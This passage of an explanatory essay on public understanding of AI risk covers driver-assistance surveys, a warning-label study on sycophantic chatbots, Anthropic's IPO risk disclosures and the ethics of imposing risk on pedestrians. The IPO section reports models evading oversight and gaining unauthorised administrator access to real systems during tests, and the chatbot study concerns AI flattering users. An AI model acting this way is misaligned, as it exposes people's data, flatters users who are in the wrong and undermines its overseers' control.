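An error rate is harder to learn from experience. If an AI misses one broken bone in twenty and a doctor uses it on 60 patients with fractures a year, it will miss about three of them, and she will hear about a miss only if someone finds the fracture later. In *Investigating the Clinical Value in Relation to Implementation and Use*, a study of a real fracture tool, emergency clinicians appeared to rely heavily on the tool's accuracy, although they thought its diagnosis had to fit their own examination. Only 56 clinicians answered the survey, and their satisfaction with the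 tool doesn't show whether they knew how often it was wrong. A better survey would ask clinicians for the tool's miss rate and check their answers against the manual.

### Drivers who overestimate their cars

In 2022 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation, surveyed about 600 regular users of partial automation, which still needs an attentive driver. According to *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (IIHS, 2022), 53% of Cadillac Super Cruise users were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving, as were 42% of Tesla Autopilot users and 12% of Nissan ProPILOT Assist users.

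IIHS suspected that design and marketing contributed to the difference, since Super Cruise advertisements showed drivers clapping along to a song. The owners also differed in age and sex, so the cars may not explain all of it. Carmakers have changed these systems since 2022, so the percentages may be out of date.

In a newer survey, IIHS showed 1,260 owners a video of a driver steering gently within the lane and asked how their own system would respond. They tended to answer that it would keep helping to steer. That was correct for the Ford and Nissan systems, but the Tesla and General Motors systems stop keeping the car in its lane when the driver steers. Tesla and General Motors owners who get this wrong may think the car is steering when it isn't.

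The drivers' stated behaviour nevertheless matched how their cars actually worked. IIHS also asked owners whether they would keep driving hands-free past a badly positioned trailer (*Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*, 2024). Those whose systems allowed shared steering were 40% less likely to say yes, and 48% less likely when the trailer was weaving. Owners had chosen their cars and were describing what they would do, so the survey can't prove that the design caused the difference. It suggests that a carmaker can encourage safer habits without first correcting drivers' beliefs.

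Asking people whether they understand a system is also unreliable. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Perceptions of and Experiences with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) describes an online survey of 3,466 drivers. New-car buyers rated their understanding of adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, more highly than used-car buyers did, but the researchers found no difference when they tested both groups. Both had a moderate but incomplete understanding.

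Most people who had rented or borrowed a car with these systems had used them, but few said that anyone had talked to them about the systems. Borrowers were about twice as likely as renters to say that someone had.

### What a warning label changes

Drivers misjudge these systems despite widespread warnings, which raises doubts about how much warnings achieve. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested this with a chatbot in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*. Sycophancy is an AI's tendency to flatter users and agree with them even when they are wrong. Lawmakers in some American states have considered requiring warning labels on chatbots, partly to protect children.

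The researchers instructed a chatbot to treat users' behaviour as reasonable, then asked 2,610 adults to discuss a real conflict in their lives with it. They randomly assigned each participant to see no label or one of three banners. The mildest banner identified the chatbot as AI, not human. A stronger one warned that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong, and the strongest added that this had harmed people's relationships and well-being. After eight exchanges, participants rated the chatbot, how far they had been in the right, and their intention to repair the conflict.

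The mildest banner had no detectable effect. The table gives the effects of the other two compared with no label, in standard deviations. An effect of −0.18 means that a randomly chosen warned participant would give a lower rating than a randomly chosen unwarned one about 55% of the time.

| What participants rated | Warning about agreement | Warning about agreement and its harms |
|---|---|---|
| Moral trust in the chatbot | −0.18 | −0.16 |
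| Trust in its performance | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Its objectivity | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief that they had been in the right | −0.08, not significant | −0.09, not significant |
| Intention to repair the conflict | +0.06, not significant | −0.01, not significant |

The warnings slightly reduced people's trust in the chatbot but did not clearly weaken their belief that they had been right. A small benefit is still possible, since the data are compatible with the warnings having weakened that belief by as much as 0.19 or 0.20, and the researchers had set 0.15 as the smallest effect worth caring about. They also measured what people intended after one conversation, not whether anyone later apologised.

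Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the chatbot's influence may come from making people feel understood, which neither warning changed. People may also accept that flattery works on others while doubting that it works on them. The researchers cite evidence that fact-checkers' warning labels do reduce people's belief in false content, perhaps because a claim about the world is easier to doubt than a compliment.

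A company that counts a warning as a safeguard therefore has to test whether it reduces the harm. The NHS trust in the ambient scribe example did something similar when it measured how many faulty notes its clinicians corrected. Without such a test, a company can point to a banner to show that it told users about a risk, which may help it in a lawsuit, but it doesn't know whether the banner reduced the risk.

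### What Anthropic told investors and users

When Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it had to describe the risks to investors. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reported that the filing devoted over 90 pages to them. The section ran to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's IPO filing. The table compares some of the warnings reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Mills and Nolan, 2026) with the terms for people who use Claude, taken from Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025).

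| Subject | What Anthropic told investors | What Anthropic told consumers |
|---|---|---|
| Possible harm | AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" | Answers may contain serious errors even when they look accurate |
| AI acting by itself | Increasingly autonomous systems could do harm at scale without human intervention | Actions may contain errors or not work as the user intended |
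| Checking the AI | Models are getting better at evading oversight, and it may become harder to measure how well they are aligned | Users should confirm accuracy themselves before relying on an answer or action |
| Paying for harm | The whole insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophe | Use is "solely at your own risk", with a limit on what Anthropic will pay |

Where the law allows, that limit is $100 or what the user paid in the previous six months, whichever is greater. Someone paying $20 a month could claim at most $120.

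Investors also learned that four of Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. In one incident, a model used a password it had found to become an administrator, then changed settings and accessed someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks.

Other companies' terms are no more informative. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examined the terms of six AI services, including Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, as they stood in November 2025. None gave any assurance of accuracy, and all made users solely responsible for the output without guidance on how to control it. Developers publish more about their models in system cards, but Pandit and colleagues don't think it reasonable to expect ordinary consumers to consult them.

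The contrast comes partly from the law. Shareholders can sue a company that leaves out an important risk, so its lawyers have a reason to include every risk they can think of. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, who notes that long lists of risks are common. The filing and Anthropic's Risk Reports are both public, so Claude users can read them.

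Still, the warnings that Mills and Nolan quote describe what could happen without giving its probability or identifying who decided the risk was worth taking. An investor can keep her money by not buying the shares, but if the catastrophe happened, she would be exposed to it along with people who had never heard of Claude.

### Patients

Patients are usually further from the AI than users are, because someone else operates it and makes the decision. Many don't know that medicine uses AI. In *Patient perspectives about deployment of artificial intelligence decision support tools*, a survey of 313 patients at a San Francisco public hospital, 43% had heard of AI that diagnoses disease and 40% of AI that predicts illness or death, while 84% knew of commercial uses of AI. Only 5% of the people invited replied. The researchers weighted the answers to match the hospital's patients, but weighting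 can't fully correct for people who replied because AI interested them.

Patients often say they want to be told when AI is used in their care. In *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence*, 28 of 42 heart patients considered it important to hear about every use. In *Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency*, 21 members of patient advisory councils rated the statement that all patients should know how AI is used at 4.48 out of 5 on average, and the need for a way to opt out at 3.33. Both groups were small, and most of the council members had university degrees. The results suggest that patients may care more about being told than about being able to opt out.

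Others see no need for disclosure. One man in *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* said he doesn't ask a plumber what tool he uses. Staff are also divided. In *From resistance to reliance*, 10 of 18 radiologists thought patients should be informed and able to consent, while 5 thought disclosure was unnecessary if a radiologist reviewed the result. Physicians in *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence* worried about paperwork and about overwhelming patients. A data specialist in the same study asked whether surgeons should also need permission for each type of stitch.

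The comparison with stitches is only partly fair, because a surgeon who doesn't discuss stitches will still explain that the operation carries a risk of death. A hospital could likewise tell patients about the risk without listing its tools. The invented hospital could explain in its letter that its scanning service misses about 2 in every 100 cancers, and that patients should come back if their symptoms continue. That would be more useful than a sentence saying that the hospital uses AI, and it wouldn't take much longer to read.

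A few patients have asked for something close to this. One of the heart patients wanted to know about AI so that "if something goes wrong, I will know who to contact". In *Developing professional ethical guidance for healthcare AI use (PEG-AI)*, a respondent wanted to know who had made the AI and whether it had caused safety problems before. *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies* notes that hospitals do not yet have a template for reporting AI use to patients. In *Perspectives of Black, Latinx, Indigenous, and Asian Communities on Health Data Use*, 181 of 199 respondents wanted to be told if anyone used their medical information to build AI.

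None of these surveys can show whether patients know which risk somebody accepted for them. Suppose 90% of the invented hospital's patients know that an AI reads their scans. They may not know that the board accepted 40 missed cancers a year, or that it required a radiologist to read every scan too. Missed cancers rose to 100 a year when the manager ended the second reading, but a survey would still have found 90% awareness. Researchers would learn more by asking patients how many cancers they think the service misses, who approved that number, and what conditions the approval depends on.

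### Bystanders

The closest evidence on bystanders comes from drivers. *Trends in U.S. Drivers' Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, 2026) reports a nationally representative annual survey, which included 1,992 drivers in 2025. Of these, 80.6% were very or extremely concerned about malfunctions in a car that could drive itself anywhere, compared with 47.2% for partial automation. Drivers became less comfortable with using fully automated taxis between 2019 and 2025.

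These drivers were thinking about cars they might own or ride in, not cars that might hit them. The researchers also left out anyone without a driving licence and anyone who reported no real understanding of vehicle automation, which excludes children and many people who walk because they can't drive. It would be useful to stop pedestrians where driverless taxis operate and ask what they know about the cars' safety record and who allowed the cars onto the street.

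A pedestrian may realise that a car is driverless when she sees the empty front seat. By then she is already exposed to the risk, and she cannot tell how often the car fails to detect someone like her.

### Whether a pedestrian has to agree

Suppose crashes involving a city's taxis kill ten people a year, eight inside vehicles and two on foot. The city replaces the taxis with driverless ones. Deaths inside vehicles fall to three, but pedestrian deaths rise to four because the cars sometimes fail to detect people at night. Three fewer people die each year, but the risk has doubled for a woman who walks everywhere and never takes a taxi.

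The simplest view is that nobody may impose this risk on the woman without her consent. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson starts from a right not to be exposed to risk through other people's actions, although other considerations can override it. If every exposed person had to consent, the woman could veto the driverless taxis and every car with a human driver, and her neighbours could veto her coal fire because of its smoke. Hansson concludes that everyone would block everyone else. Steigleder, in *Risk and Rights*, agrees that an unqualified right would require drastic limits on people's freedom, but he doesn't think this makes imposing risks harmless.

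It is hardly fair to say that a pedestrian consents by crossing the street if her only alternative is to stay at home. Individual consent is more practical for a patient, because a hospital can often have a radiologist read her scan without the AI and leave everyone else's care unchanged.

Another approach is to add up the benefits and harms, which favours the driverless taxis because they save three lives. Hansson objects that this lets a benefit to one person justify almost any risk to another. He imagines a gas leak at a factory. Sending in a repairman would give him a 90% chance of dying, while releasing the gas would give each of 10,000 neighbours a 1 in 1,000 chance. Releasing it would kill ten people on average, but Hansson thinks a rational person could still refuse to sacrifice the repairman. Many readers will disagree, since ten deaths is a lot. It is easier to accept his more modest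 point that who bears a risk matters as well as its size.

Hansson then looks for a rule that respects each person without stopping all traffic. If everyone may drive, each driver exposes the others to risk and benefits from being allowed to do the same. This exchange doesn't help the woman, who has no fleet of taxis, so he widens it. She might live near a factory whose products she never buys, while someone else lives near the factory that makes the products she does buy. Under his final proposal, people may expose her to a risk only if it belongs to a fair system of risk-taking from which she also benefits.

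The driverless taxis might fail this test even though they save lives, because passengers get most of the benefit while more pedestrians die. If the city made the cars drive more slowly at night and pedestrian deaths fell back to two, a pedestrian would be no worse off than before and might gain from cheaper deliveries or faster ambulances. The arrangement would then be much easier to defend to her.

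Hansson calls his rule preliminary. It doesn't specify how to measure a fair share or who should decide, and the taxi company and the woman would probably give different answers. This is a strong reason to have an elected or regulatory body decide for the public. Unlike a single pedestrian, a regulator can demand the company's crash data and refuse a permit. No Arizona official had to decide whether Uber's test cars were safe enough before one of them killed Elaine Herzberg.

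A regulator can still make the wrong decision. It may lack important facts, as the FAA did when it let the 737 MAX keep flying without knowing Boeing's simulator result. Elected officials may also favour the majority who take taxis over the minority who walk, and some pedestrians are children or visitors who can't vote.

It would probably be best for a regulator to decide, using something like Hansson's test. The regulator would publish the expected deaths for pedestrians and passengers separately and explain why it considered that division of risk fair. The woman would have no veto, but she or a pedestrians' association could challenge the published figures.

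A pedestrian deserves more protection while self-driving cars are still being tested. In *Radiology artificial intelligence for prioritized imaging and diagnosis of lung cancer*, a member of the public in Northern Ireland suggested giving patients a choice about AI only until it was "tried and tested". A city can't give every pedestrian that choice, so it has to protect them in other ways during trials, such as limiting the cars' speed or requiring a second person in each car. Uber had stopped using a second person before the crash in Tempe.
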